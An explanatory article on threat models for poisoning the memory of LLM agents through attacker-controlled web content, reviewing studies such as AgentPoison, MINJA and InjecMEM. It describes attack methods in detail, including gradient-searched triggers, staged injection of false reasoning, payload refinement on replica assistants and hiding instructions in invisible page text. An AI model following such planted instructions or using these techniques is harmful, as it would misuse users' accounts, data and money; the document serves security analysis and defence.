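# Threat models for agent memory: what an attacker who controls web content can and cannot do

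## How agent memory works and what a threat model states

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as those for opening web pages, searching an inbox, filling in forms, or running commands. Many agents also have a memory, which consists of notes from earlier tasks that the agent consults when it starts a new one. Memory poisoning is the planting of false or harmful entries in those notes. An attacker can do this without breaking into the system, by putting text on a web page that the agent reads during an ordinary task. If part of that text is saved in the notes, it can affect later tasks that have nothing to do with the page.

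Security analysts begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do. A web-content attacker can only place text in outside content that the agent may read, such as web pages, emails and shared documents. This position is weak in some respects, but how weak depends on the mechanisms that connect what the agent reads to what it does later.

### Agents, sessions and the context window

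An agent works in a loop. The model writes a short piece of reasoning, picks a tool and supplies its arguments, then uses what the tool returns to decide its next step. *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of agents diverted from their tasks by planted text, calls the returned text an observation, which is the common term. For a shopping agent, one observation might be the full text of a product page. The loop runs until the agent completes the task or uses up its budget. The whole sequence of observations, reasoning and actions is called a trajectory.

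All of this has to fit in the context window, the stretch of text that the model can process at one time. The window opens with the system prompt, in which the developer sets out the agent's role, tools and standing rules. The user's request comes next, followed by the observations as they accumulate. A person reading this text would see that some of it comes from the developer, some from the user and some from strangers, but the model receives one long sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that this sequence has no structural boundary between instructions and data.

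A session is one continuous conversation or task. When it ends, the context window empties and the model retains nothing. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory systems, describes language models as natively stateless, meaning that each run is independent of the last unless the surrounding program supplies earlier information. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) argues that larger windows only delay the problem. Weeks or months of use will exceed any window, and the model can overlook even a remark that still fits, such as the user mentioning that they are vegetarian, among hours of talk about programming. So developers store notes outside the model and retrieve a few of them when they seem relevant.

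### Writing to memory and reading from it

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, give a compact notation for this arrangement. M is the memory store, the saved entries that the agent keeps from one session to the next. W is the memory writer, the component that decides what to save. R is the retriever, which selects saved entries and places them in the context in a later session. G is the generator, the language model that produces the answer or the action. The input to a session is U, which has two parts: the user's request q and any outside content d that comes with it, such as a web page. After the session the store becomes

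M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

that is, the old entries together with whatever the writer took from the session. The writer has M as an input because what deserves saving depends on what the store already holds. In a later session the user brings a new input U′, and the answer y is

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)).

The web page d does not appear in this second formula, so it can affect y only through M′. The generator receives only the part of M′ that the retriever picks for U′. An attacker who wrote d therefore needs W to save content that serves the attack and R to select it later, but controls neither directly.

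In some assistants, including ChatGPT, the model itself saves an entry by calling a memory tool during the conversation. In others, a separate program monitors the conversation and selects what to keep. Pulipaka and colleagues note that a separate memory manager may run after the fact, when the hostile text has already entered the pipeline and a check during the conversation comes too late.

The union sign in the first formula is a simplification, since it suggests that the store only grows. Real memory writers also rewrite, merge and delete entries. For this reason, *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that follows poisoned text through five memory systems, leaves the form of the update open. In its formulation, the system retrieves once, before a session starts, and writes once, after it ends. Other systems query the store at every turn, so a later message can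 bring up an entry that the first message did not.

### The main designs

The simplest design, a sliding window, has no separate store. The program carries the text of past sessions into the new context and cuts off the oldest part when space runs out. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, write the update as Truncate(M ⊕ C, L), where C is the text of the latest session, ⊕ means joining texts end to end and L is the limit in tokens. Recent text stays in the context whether or not it is relevant, so an attacker's text remains there until enough newer text pushes it out.

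A vector store keeps the full record of each conversation and selects from it later. The program cuts the record into chunks, indexes them, and searches the index when the user writes something new. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested a version that uses 512-character chunks and puts the eight best matches into the context at each turn. Before agents had memories, engineers used the same technique to let a model consult a fixed collection, such as a company's policy documents. *SMSR* (2026), a paper on defending such stores, observes that an agent instead adds to its own memory continuously in normal operation, so an attacker can get in through the same process that makes the agent more useful over time.

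When memory is an explicit list, the agent has a tool for adding items about the user (preferences, reminders, contacts), and the program places the entire list in the system prompt at every turn, so R(U′, M′) = M′. An attacker's entry that reaches the list doesn't have to compete with other entries to be retrieved. But a user can open the list and read it, which is hardly practical with thousands of indexed chunks.

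Mem0, an open-source memory system, stores facts extracted from conversations. In the design that Chhikara and colleagues published in 2025, a language model first reads the newest pair of messages, along with a running summary of the conversation and the ten messages before the pair, and writes candidate facts. For each candidate, the system then fetches the ten most similar stored facts, and the model chooses one of four operations: add the candidate, update an existing fact with it, delete a fact that it contradicts, or do nothing. A variant stores a graph with people, places and things as nodes and relations such as "lives in" as links.

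Agents that browse the web often store the raw record, or trajectory, of a whole task, including the text of every page the agent saw, and reuse it as an example in similar later tasks. *Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies agents of this type. In its set-up, the old trajectory enters the context as if it were the earlier part of the current conversation, so a product description written by a stranger appears within what looks like the agent's own experience.

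For an attacker, the main difference between these designs is whether a model rewrites the text before it is stored. Raw memory, such as sliding windows, chunked transcripts and task records, keeps the session record verbatim. Consolidated memory stores a model's summary of the record or separate facts drawn from it. An instruction planted in a web page enters raw memory word for word, though a chunk boundary may split it. It enters consolidated memory only if its meaning survives the rewriting, which the attacker cannot observe. Experiments have found that consolidation sometimes filters out hostile text and sometimes turns it into a harmless-looking statement about the user.

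### How a retriever measures similarity

Several of these designs have to find, among many entries, the few that bear on the new request. Matching words would miss too much, since a note about "running shoes" ought to turn up for a question about "trainers". Retrievers therefore use embeddings. An embedding model converts a piece of text into a list of numbers, typically hundreds of them, in such a way that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Such a list defines a direction in space, and the usual measure of closeness between two texts is the cosine of the angle between their directions:

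cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists item by item and adds the products. The denominator is the product of the two lengths, so a list gains no advantage from having larger numbers. For example, with only two numbers per text, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24 / 25, or 0.96, and count as close, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) give 0, which means no similarity.

In top-k selection, the retriever embeds the user's new request, computes its cosine similarity with every stored entry, and passes the k highest-scoring entries to the model. The value of k is configurable, and Das and colleagues set it to eight or ten.

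Two properties of this procedure matter for security. First, an entry with a low score is still retrieved if fewer than k others score higher. A store with fewer than k entries returns all of them for any request, unless the system also sets a minimum score, as the graph variant of Mem0 does in one of its two search methods. A payload that would never be retrieved from a crowded store may therefore be retrieved every time for a new user. Second, cosine similarity compares the meanings of texts but does not account for who wrote them or whether they are true. For a question about games, a false statement about the user's taste in games scores as well as a true one.

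Retrieving memories by similarity also makes the attack harder. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang and colleagues give the example of a payload saved during a shopping task, which may never be retrieved when the user books a flight because the two texts are too dissimilar. The attacker has to guess what the user will ask about later and word the payload to match.

### Indirect prompt injection, with and without memory

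In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in outside content, and a model that reads them treats them as if they came from its user or operator. This works because the context window is undivided, so an order in a product description looks much like an order from the user, and models are trained to follow orders. Das and colleagues call the result a confused deputy, an old term from computer security, because the agent holds the user's credentials and authority and a stranger's text induces it to use them for the stranger. In the formal model of *AgentDrift*, the attacker controls the content of one observation and does not change the user's instruction, the model's weights or the tools.

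Without memory, such an attack works only while the hostile text is in the context, and that text is gone when the session closes. With memory, its effects can carry into later sessions. *MemoryDojo*, by Yang and colleagues, gives the example of an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices also sent to a certain address. An agent without memory that falls for it may leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the supposed preference may forward every later invoice too, long after the email has left the context.

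Text saved to memory lasts longer, and it can also lose the record of where it came from. While the agent is reading a web page, the program can identify the text as output from a browsing tool, and some defences rely on that. Once the text is saved, many systems give it to the model in the system prompt or as background about the user. Das and colleagues argue that defences built for untrusted tool output then miss it, and that models trained to give the system prompt special weight may give the saved text more weight than they gave the page. Systems differ in this respect, and developers can choose to store an entry's origin with it, but Dash and colleagues report that current systems have no robust mechanism for doing so.

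Dash and colleagues describe memory poisoning as taking less effort than ordinary injection, because the attacker needs only one successful write, whereas an ordinary injection has to be present every time. This is right about persistence, but it makes the attack sound easier than it is. One of the three attacker objectives listed in the same paper is for the poisoned memory to be retrieved in a future session and have some influence on what the agent does there, which a write alone does not achieve. An ordinary injection acts at once, and the attacker can often infer the kind of task from the page it is on, while a poisoned memory has to wait for a task that the attacker knows little about.

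### A seller's product page

Zou and colleagues describe a scenario that includes every stage. A seller on an online marketplace offers decorative skins for Xbox controllers and hides instructions in the text of the product page. A user asks a browser agent to shop for a skin with a Batman design. The agent views the seller's page among others and finishes the shopping normally, and the program saves the trajectory, including the page text. Some days later, the user asks the same agent to research good games on Reddit. The retriever returns the record of the shopping trip because both tasks concern gaming. With that record in its context, the agent posts a favourable review of the seller's product, although the user never asked for one.

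The attack has to get through four steps, any of which can fail:

- Exposure: the agent reads the seller's page during the shopping task. It might have chosen other listings.
- Writing: the writer saves the payload, meaning the seller's text with everything in it designed to get it stored, retrieved and obeyed. A writer that kept only the user's own words would have dropped it.
- Retrieval: the retriever selects the shopping record when the user asks about games. A request about tax forms would probably have called up something else.
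- Use: the model acts on the planted instruction. It may instead ignore the text, or recognise it for what it is.

In the notation, the seller's page is part of d, the shopping request is q, and the request about games is U′. The seller takes no part in the second session and does nothing on Reddit.

Because the attack spans two sites, it can succeed even if a cautious developer lets the agent act only on the current task's site and the agent obeys that limit in both sessions. During the shopping task, the agent could not post on Reddit, so an instruction to post there would have had no effect. The agent's memory carries the harmful instruction into the second task, when the agent has permission to post on Reddit because the user sent it there.

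This scenario needs some care as evidence because Zou and colleagues tested it on sandboxed copies of websites and without a retriever. They paired earlier and later tasks by embedding similarity, assuming a real system would have made the same match, and put the poisoned record into the context themselves. For the main results, they also inserted the payload into records of earlier tasks, so that exposure was certain. Their success rates therefore measure use of the poisoned record, given that the earlier steps have worked.

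### What a threat model states

A threat model states the assumptions under which a security result holds. A claim that an agent "resists memory poisoning" means little unless it specifies the attacker, because an agent may withstand every hostile web page and still fail against a person with a password to its database. The parts of a threat model vary little between analyses. The following one for the product-page attack takes the attacker's powers from Zou and colleagues and the division of trust from Das and colleagues.

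| Part | The product-page attack |
|---|---|
| What is protected | The user's money and accounts, and whatever the agent posts or buys in the user's name |
| Who is trusted | The user and the agent's developer. Authors of outside content are not |
| What the attacker wants | Purchases or favourable reviews on another site, while the shopping task finishes normally so that the user suspects nothing |
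| What the attacker controls | Text in product descriptions, forum posts and similar user-written parts of web pages |
| What the attacker knows | How web agents generally work, which actions they can take, what kinds of sites and tasks are common. Not the user's actual requests, their timing or the contents of the store |
| What the attacker observes | Unspecified. A seller would at least see a published review |
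| What is excluded | Among other things, direct access to the store, memory shared between users, consolidated memory, and attacks on the network or the browser |

Knowledge and observation are easy to confuse. Knowledge is what the attacker has before the attack begins, such as the fact that a certain assistant keeps an explicit list. Observation is the feedback the attacker gets during the attack, which determines whether they can learn from failures. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), a study of memory attacks on agents such as OpenClaw and Claude Code, assumes the attacker can neither query the victim's agent nor see its outputs. Such an attacker can still learn a good deal beforehand, for instance by installing the same software and practising on it.

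Exclusions also need checking, because analysts make them for different reasons. Zou and colleagues exclude direct access to the store because they consider it unrealistic for a marketplace seller. They exclude consolidated memory because testing the many combinations of summarising, retrieving and updating would have taken too many resources. Their results give no reason to think consolidated memory is safe, and they list it as a question for future work.

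Nearly every analysis of this attacker states, in its entry on control, that the attacker cannot write to the memory store. This means the attacker cannot insert an entry directly, having no database password or access to the user's device. The attacker can still cause a write by giving the agent something to read that the writer will save. In the product-page attack, the program saves the seller's text without anyone breaking a rule. The restriction does prevent the attacker from choosing when the write happens and what form it takes, but how much protection that gives depends on the writer.

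## What the attacker can reach, know and observe

An attacker who cannot write to the victim's memory store might still be able to read it, or might have their own copy of the same product to practise on. "No access" can cover all of these cases, so a threat model should specify for each part of the agent whether the attacker can read the victim's copy, whether they can change it, and whether they can experiment on another copy.

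### Seven parts of the system

**Memory store.** Reading the store would tell the attacker which entries a payload has to beat. Under top-k selection, a poisoned entry m enters the context for a request q when

cos(E(q), E(m)) > s_k(q)

where E is the embedding model and s_k(q) is the k-th highest score among the entries already there. An attacker who has read the store can compute s_k for any request they care to guess and reword the payload until it clears the bar. Without the store, they don't know how high the bar is. An attacker who can insert entries bypasses the memory writer altogether. A practice copy has the same writer and retriever as the victim's, but its entries are ones the attacker made up.

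**Model weights.** A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. An attacker who has them can run a gradient search, which uses the gradient to estimate how swapping each token of the input would change the probability of a chosen output, and so improve a text step by step. Some developers publish their models' weights. When a developer keeps them secret, outsiders can only send the model text and read its replies. An attacker who could change the weights could train the harmful behaviour into the model and would not need to tamper with its memory.

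**System prompt.** A system prompt may contain the rules for saving memories, so reading it helps the attacker write a payload that fits them. An attacker who could change the system prompt would not need to poison memory, because an instruction placed there takes effect in every session without being saved to memory or retrieved from it.

**Embedding model.** An attacker who knows the embedding model can compute similarity scores in advance, and one who has its weights can use gradients to search for high-scoring text. An attacker who could replace the victim's embedding model could match any entry to any request, but none of the attacks below assumes this ability.

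**User queries.** An attacker who knew the user's future requests would avoid most of the guesswork about what the agent will retrieve. The ability to change those requests, even by adding a few words, is much more powerful, and one well-known attack depends on it.

**Tool list.** The attacker needs some idea of the agent's tools, because a payload has to name an action the agent can perform. A web-content attacker cannot add or alter tools but controls what a browsing tool returns for one page. *MemoryDojo*, by Yang and colleagues, also forbids its attacker to change any later tool results, so only memory can carry the attack. Real page owners have more freedom because they can keep a page online and edit it. The attack on sliding-window memory in *Zombie Agents*, by Yang and colleagues, needs the page to stay online because its payload sends the agent back to it for a fresh copy of the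 text.

**Feedback.** The author of a web page sees only the agent's effects on the outside world, such as a published review, an order or an email, while someone who uses the agent sees every answer it gives them. In some systems the user also approves what gets saved, which the author of a page cannot do.

For a web-content attacker whose target uses a publicly available assistant, access comes out roughly as follows.

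| Part | Read the victim's copy | Change the victim's copy | Experiment on another copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory store | No | Only by way of the memory writer | Yes, with invented entries |
| Model weights | Only if the developer published them | No | Published models in full, others by sending text |
| System prompt | Not directly, though other customers may have much the same one | No | Yes |
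| Embedding model | Only if it is public and the attacker knows which one it is | No | Yes, with a public model as a stand-in |
| User queries | No | No | Yes, with guessed requests |
| Tool list | Often, from the product's documentation | No, apart from the content of a page | Yes |
| Feedback | Only effects visible from outside | No | Yes, including what the agent saves and does |

### Direct writing: AgentPoison

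*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can insert a small number of entries into an agent's memory or into the knowledge base it consults. The paper justifies this on the grounds that an outside company may host the store, or that the agent may rely on a collection nobody has verified, such as Wikipedia pages that anyone can edit. The Wikipedia example treats a person who can only edit web pages as a direct-write attacker. This is fair when a program copies pages into a collection word for word, but the component that writes an agent's memory may drop or rephrase the text.

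In the stores that Chen and colleagues attack, each entry pairs an earlier request with the agent's solution, and the retriever compares a new request with the earlier ones. The attacker's entries contain a trigger, a short phrase added to the request, and a solution that demonstrates a harmful action, such as a sudden stop by a driving agent. When a user's request contains the same trigger, the retriever should return the planted entries and the model should imitate them. To find a good trigger x, the attacker solves

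minimise L_uni(x) + λ · L_cpt(x), subject to L_tar(x) ≤ η_tar and L_coh(x) ≤ η_coh

L_uni falls as requests with the trigger move away from ordinary requests in the embedding space, L_cpt falls as the triggered requests move closer together, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The constraints require the model to produce the harmful action and the trigger to read naturally. The search starts from a phrase related to the agent's task and uses the embedding model's gradients to choose which tokens to swap. A successful trigger moves the request into a region of the embedding space that contains only the attacker's entries.

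Chen and colleagues tested the method on a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a health-records agent. They report that, with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned, the retriever returned a poisoned entry in 82% of cases and the attack succeeded from end to end in 63%, while ordinary performance fell by less than 1%. The abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which is easily mistaken for the end-to-end result. They also found that triggers optimised on one embedding model worked on others, including an OpenAI model whose weights they did not have.

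These AgentPoison results assume an attacker who has write access to the agent's memory and can also get the trigger into the victim's request. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026), which proposes a detector for poisoned entries, points out that the second power requires control over the query channel, for instance through the program's front end. Gowda found that the retriever returned a planted entry every time when the user's request contained the trigger, and 25% of the time when it did not. A web-content attacker has neither power, so the AgentPoison results give little idea of what a hostile page can do to an agent's memory.

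### Poisoning memory as a user: MINJA

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removes both powers. Its attacker can use the agent as any customer would and see its answers, but cannot edit the store or alter anyone else's requests. This is the standard example of a query-only attacker. The attack, called MINJA, targets requests that contain a certain term, such as a patient's identifier, and tries to make the agent answer them with another patient's data.

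The obstacle is that the agent writes its own records. Each consists of a request and the reasoning the agent produced for it, so the attacker has to get the agent to produce the false reasoning itself. MINJA does this in stages:

- The attacker asks an ordinary question about the victim and appends a false explanation of why the agent should look under the other patient's identifier.
- The agent adopts the explanation as a step in its own reasoning, answers accordingly, and saves the record.
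- The attacker asks again with part of the explanation removed. The earlier record now serves as an example, and the agent fills in the missing step.
- After several rounds the explanation is gone from the request. The store then holds an innocent-looking question paired with false reasoning in the agent's own words.

The last record is the most useful to the attacker because its plain question about the victim closely resembles what the victim will ask. Dong and colleagues report an average write rate of 98.2% and attack success rate of 76.8% across shopping, health-records and question-answering agents built on GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

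In this set-up, the user's feedback on an answer partly determines whether the agent keeps the record, so the attacker can approve their own poisoned record. The attack also needs a store that the attacker and the victim share. Dong and colleagues say that shared stores are common in existing agent frameworks and that, where each user has a separate store, an attacker could still hijack an account. Zou and colleagues object that sharing is unrealistic because users typically have their own memory banks. That seems right for personal assistants, but less so for an agent that serves a whole hospital or support desk. With separate stores and no stolen account, a query-only attacker can poison only their own memory. A web-content attacker doesn't need a shared store, because the victim's agent reads the page and saves the text in the victim's store.

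### The January 2026 re-test

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, suspected that MINJA's results depended heavily on favourable conditions, above all a store with few records. They repeated the attack on a health-records agent whose memory was shared by staff, using one pair of patients and 50 wordings of the false explanation. In the baseline, the store began empty, the attacker sent two poisoned requests, and the retriever returned up to three records. They then started from a store with six genuine records, two about the victim and four on general health matters.

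| Starting store | Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six genuine records | 3 | about 6% | 0% |
| Six genuine records, four poisoned requests | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six genuine records, four poisoned requests | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six genuine records were enough to nearly stop the attack, though apparently for different reasons in the two models. With GPT-4o-mini, the retriever rarely returned the poisoned records. It ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Genuine questions naming only the victim were closer to the test question than poisoned ones that also named a second patient. With Llama, the agent accepted the poisoned instructions nearly every time but followed the correct examples when it answered. Increasing the number of poisoned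 requests from two to four made no significant difference when the retriever returned three records.

Retrieving more records helped the attacker. In the last row, the retriever returns all ten records in the store, six genuine and four poisoned. Even then, GPT-4o-mini used the wrong patient's data in only 38% of trials.

The experiment is too small to support Sunil and colleagues' conclusion that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be very hard to attack in this way. It covers one pair of patients, and a retriever that compares meanings instead of spelling could rank the records differently. Sunil and colleagues also added the two records about the victim and the four general ones together, so the experiment cannot show which of them made the attack harder. If the two about the victim did, the difficulty depends on the number of genuine records on the attacked topic,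 and a large hospital may hold very few for a particular patient.

Gowda's tests with an embedding-based retriever support the same conclusion. In a store of 1,000 synthetic entries, ten MINJA-type entries reached the top five for 14% of the targeted requests. In another store of the same size, built partly from encyclopaedic passages that resembled one another more closely, the figure was 58%. A query-only attacker's chances therefore depend heavily on what else the store contains, which this attacker cannot see.

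### One interaction: InjecMEM

MINJA takes several rounds, whereas the attacker in *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) can send the agent only one message. The attacker also cannot see any of the memory system, including the stored entries, the embedding model and the model that summarises conversations. The attacker wants the agent to give a fixed output whenever someone later asks about a chosen topic, such as health.

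The message has two parts, an anchor and a command. The anchor consists of words and subtopics typical of the topic, so that the memory system files the message under that topic and retrieves it for many different questions. The command is a short string, found by gradient search, that pushes the model towards the chosen output. The attacker cannot know where in a long context the retrieved message will appear or what will surround it, so the search averages over many mock contexts and positions within them.

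On MemoryOS, a memory system with short-, mid- and long-term layers, the poisoned message reached the context in 46.5% of later questions on the topic. The model produced the chosen output in 76.6% of those cases, so both happened in 35.6% of the questions. On MemGPT, another memory system, both happened in 18.1%. Three older types of attack text, combined with the same kind of anchor, never produced the output on MemoryOS.

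Tian and colleagues give their attacker full access to the weights of the agent's main model, which a gradient search requires. They say they did this to isolate the memory system's weaknesses, because other work already covers how attacks transfer between models, and because an observable model makes results easier to reproduce. Before building the mock contexts, they also used published extraction methods to recover how the system formats memories for the model. The phrase "a single interaction" therefore refers only to the poisoning, which takes a good deal of preparation.

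Their own transfer tests show how much the weights matter. The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model from the open Qwen2.5 family.

| Model that receives the command | Success given retrieval, optimised on 7B only | Success given retrieval, optimised on 1.5B and 7B together |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.4% | 73.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 75.6% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0% | 36.8% |
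| Qwen2.5 14B | 0% | 64.2% |

A command built for one size of model failed completely on other sizes in the same family until the search included a second size. A command optimised jointly for Qwen and Mistral models scored 0% on a Llama model. Three separately optimised commands joined end to end worked on all three families, at rates from 66% to 78%, but this requires the weights of a model from each family. White-box access is therefore a realistic assumption for an agent built on a published model or a fine-tuned version of one. These experiments are not evidence that the attack would work on a model when its weights and those of all related models are secret.

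### Where a web-content attacker fits

Gowda's paper gives these levels of access a formal definition. An attacker is a triple (Q, n, α), where Q is the set of victim requests to influence, n is the number of entries to inject, and α is the access model:

- WRITE: the attacker may insert any text at all, as in AgentPoison.
- QUERY: the attacker may insert only what the agent would store by itself in response to a legitimate user's requests, as in MINJA.
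- SINGLE: the attacker has one entry, with its content fixed in advance, as in InjecMEM.

Gowda treats each of these as a restriction of the one before. In the experiments, Gowda inserts 15 InjecMEM-style entries, although the definition of SINGLE calls for one. That attack's 7% retrieval rate in Gowda's test is also hard to compare with Tian and colleagues' 46.5%, because Gowda generated the entries from templates and used a different memory system.

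A web-content attacker doesn't fit on this scale. In the notation used earlier, a QUERY attacker chooses the user's request q and runs the session, while a web-content attacker chooses part of the outside content d and someone else chooses q. A hostile page can put more into the store than any question could if the agent saves whole page texts, but nothing if it saves only the user's own words. SINGLE seems closer. Tian and colleagues illustrate a version in which a compromised tool returns an email containing the payload and the agent saves it, but their attacker knows that the message has arrived. A web-content attacker usually doesn't know this, and may publish the text on many pages in the hope that several get read, so n is neither fixed at one nor under the attacker's control.

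Gowda's measure of success also leaves out two steps that a web-content attack depends on, which are the agent's exposure to the content and the writing of that content to memory. It assumes the entries are already in the store and multiplies the rate of retrieval by the rate of harmful action after retrieval. That assumption suits an attacker who can write to the store directly, but it makes a web-content attack look more reliable than it is.

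The ranking of attackers from strong to weak is only partial. A direct-write attacker can do everything to a memory store that the others can. Whether a query-only attacker or a web-content attacker is better placed depends on the agent. The query-only attacker does well where many users share a memory, and the web-content attacker does well where each user has their own and the agent reads widely.

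### Black-box, white-box and practice on a copy

Security researchers call an attacker white-box if they can see a system's internals and black-box if they can only supply inputs and, at most, watch outputs. A single label can mislead for an agent, because an attacker may have different access to each of its components. Chen and colleagues' attacker has white-box access to the embedding model. Tian and colleagues' attacker has white-box access to the language model but only black-box access to memory. Das and colleagues describe their attacker as having white-box access to the system prompt, the memory design and the tools, but not the model's weights, and they call their attack search black-box.

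The table compares what each study grants. The last four rows are attacks through outside content alone.

| Study | What the attacker knows | What the attacker does not know | How the payload takes shape | Feedback from the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Embedding model, including its weights | Not central, given write access | Gradient search | None stated |
| Dong and colleagues | A term that the victim's requests will contain | Stored records beyond what a user can see | Repeated requests to the victim's own system | All answers to the attacker's requests |
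| Tian and colleagues | Language model's weights, format of the context | Stored entries, embedding model, summarising model | Gradient search on mock contexts | At most one reply |
| Zou and colleagues | General workings of web agents, common sites and tasks | Actual tasks, their timing, stored entries | Three fixed strategies | Unspecified |
| Yang and colleagues, *Zombie Agents* | In effect, the type of memory | Weights, stored entries, user's history | Separate designs for two types of memory | Unspecified |
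| Pulipaka and colleagues | Plausible later requests | Weights, system prompt, writer, retriever, stored entries | Search guided by what test assistants save | None |
| Das and colleagues | System prompt, memory design, tools | Weights, the agent's internal state | Search guided by trial runs on a replica | A successful theft of data |

Two of the black-box attackers know more than the term "black-box" implies. The *Zombie Agents* attacker is assumed to have no access to the agent's internals, but the payloads come in one version for sliding windows and another for similarity search, so knowing which one the victim uses would help the attacker considerably.

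The other case is the sleeper study by Pulipaka and colleagues, whose attacker has no access to the victim's weights, system prompt, memory writer, retriever or store. To produce the payload, though, one language model proposes a reusable template, and the researchers test on a batch of documents whether it gets the assistant to save the intended memory. A second model reviews the failures and may find, for example, that the assistant ignored the text, treated it as untrusted, or found nothing in it about the user. The first model then revises the template, and the researchers choose the final version by its write rate on assistants not used in the search. They can also use an embedding function to reword the memory so that it is closer to plausible future user requests.

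This is consistent with the threat model because the attacker tests on assistants other than the victim's. An attacker with no access to the victim's system may still have unlimited access to a similar one. Anyone can open an account with a public assistant, feed it hostile documents and inspect what it remembers. Failed attempts take little effort, and the victim never learns of them. Das and colleagues' search generates eight variants of an email per round and runs the agent on each. It lasts up to 40 rounds, so the attacker can test up to 320 variants before sending the victim anything. The victim's agent reveals only whether the stolen data arrived, but by then the attacker has already refined the payload using detailed feedback from the replica.

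An attacker's own copy of a product has the same model, usual instructions, memory writer, retriever and tools as other customers' copies. It cannot reproduce the victim's stored entries or future requests, so practice should help more with getting text saved than with getting it retrieved. The missing entries can matter a lot. In the re-test of MINJA, six genuine records nearly stopped the attack, and an attacker's own account would lack those records. Practice also becomes less useful when the provider updates the product.

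Some agents have no public counterpart. A company may build one for internal use, with its own instructions, a fine-tuned model and a memory design it has never described. The attacker then has to practise on an imitation based on guesses. How much this hinders the attack depends on the payload. Strings found by gradient search can fail on a model of another size from the same family, as they did in Tian and colleagues' tests. Payloads in ordinary language may carry over better if they are selected because they work on several assistants. This is presumably why Pulipaka and colleagues selected theirs by testing them on assistants that were not used in the search.

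### Why analysts grant knowledge an attacker may lack

Das and colleagues give two reasons for letting their attacker know the system prompt, memory design and tools. First, security benchmarks standardly make this generous assumption to get an upper bound, since a defence that holds against a well-informed attacker should also hold against a less informed one. Second, an attacker can learn much of this by replicating a public deployment and probing the replica. Cryptographers follow a similar rule, Kerckhoffs's principle, and design ciphers to remain secure when the enemy knows everything about them except the key, because designs leak and are hard to change afterwards.

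Gowda applies the rule to a defence by giving the attacker the detector's exact settings, including the threshold above which it rejects an entry. Otherwise, a good result might only mean that the attacker had not yet found the threshold. Tian and colleagues give the attacker the weights for a different reason, which is to remove one source of uncertainty so that they can study another. This makes the experiment clean, but its results are not an estimate of risk.

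When a defence stops an attacker who is assumed to be well informed, that is good evidence for the defence. If the attack succeeds, whether a real attacker would also succeed depends on how hard the assumed knowledge is to get. Das and colleagues' success rates may be roughly accurate for a public email assistant that anyone can sign up for and test. They are better read as an upper bound for a company's private agent, whose system prompt and memory design an outsider has never seen.

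## How attacker-controlled content reaches the agent

An attacker who has refined a payload on a practice copy still needs the victim's agent to read it. That depends on what the user asks for and which pages the agent opens. The attacker doesn't decide either, but some routes give the attacker more influence over these choices than others.

### Web pages, posts and messages

Attackers have the most freedom on their own websites, where they control everything the server sends, including parts that no visitor sees, and can change it at any time. The difficulty is getting the agent to visit. The user's task has to lead to a search in which the page ranks well, and the agent then has to choose it from the results. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a site that posed as a well-known betting brand and had a footer line presenting the site to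 AI systems as the only source to trust.

Posting on someone else's site avoids this difficulty, because the site already has visitors. The seller of controller skins relied on this. A review, listing or forum post can also reach an agent whose user asked for that site by name. But the attacker has to work within the site's rules, and the operator may limit the length, strip the formatting or delete the post.

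In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for planted instructions, using about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They sorted the instructions by who had placed them.

| Who placed the text | Injections | Pages | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
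| Authors of listings, job posts and similar | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users commenting on forums, blogs or social media | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

Many of the operators were trying to keep scrapers away from their content, so the table includes more than attackers. It probably also undercounts user posts. Google, which also scanned Common Crawl, notes that the archive skips sites that require a login and therefore misses most social media.

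Email and shared documents let an attacker send the text to a chosen person. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes attackers placing instructions in the data that Gemini uses in Google Workspace, and says this may work without direct input from the user. An assistant that sorts incoming mail automatically would be an example. The attacker needs only an address, but a spam filter may catch the message, and the agent still has to open it.

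### Hidden text

A person sees a page after the browser has laid it out. An agent may receive the raw HTML, text extracted from it, a structured outline of the page, or a screenshot. An attacker can include text in some of these formats while hiding it from people who view the page.

Unit 42 found attackers hiding text by setting the font size to zero, moving the text far outside the visible window, or matching its colour to the background. Others put the text in the attributes of HTML elements, or in a script that assembles it after the page has loaded, when a security scanner may already have finished. One page, an advertisement for military glasses, contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it, and a filter would have had to catch them all. White-on-white text does not show in a screenshot, but an extractor that collects the text of every element without checking how it displays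 will pass it to the model.

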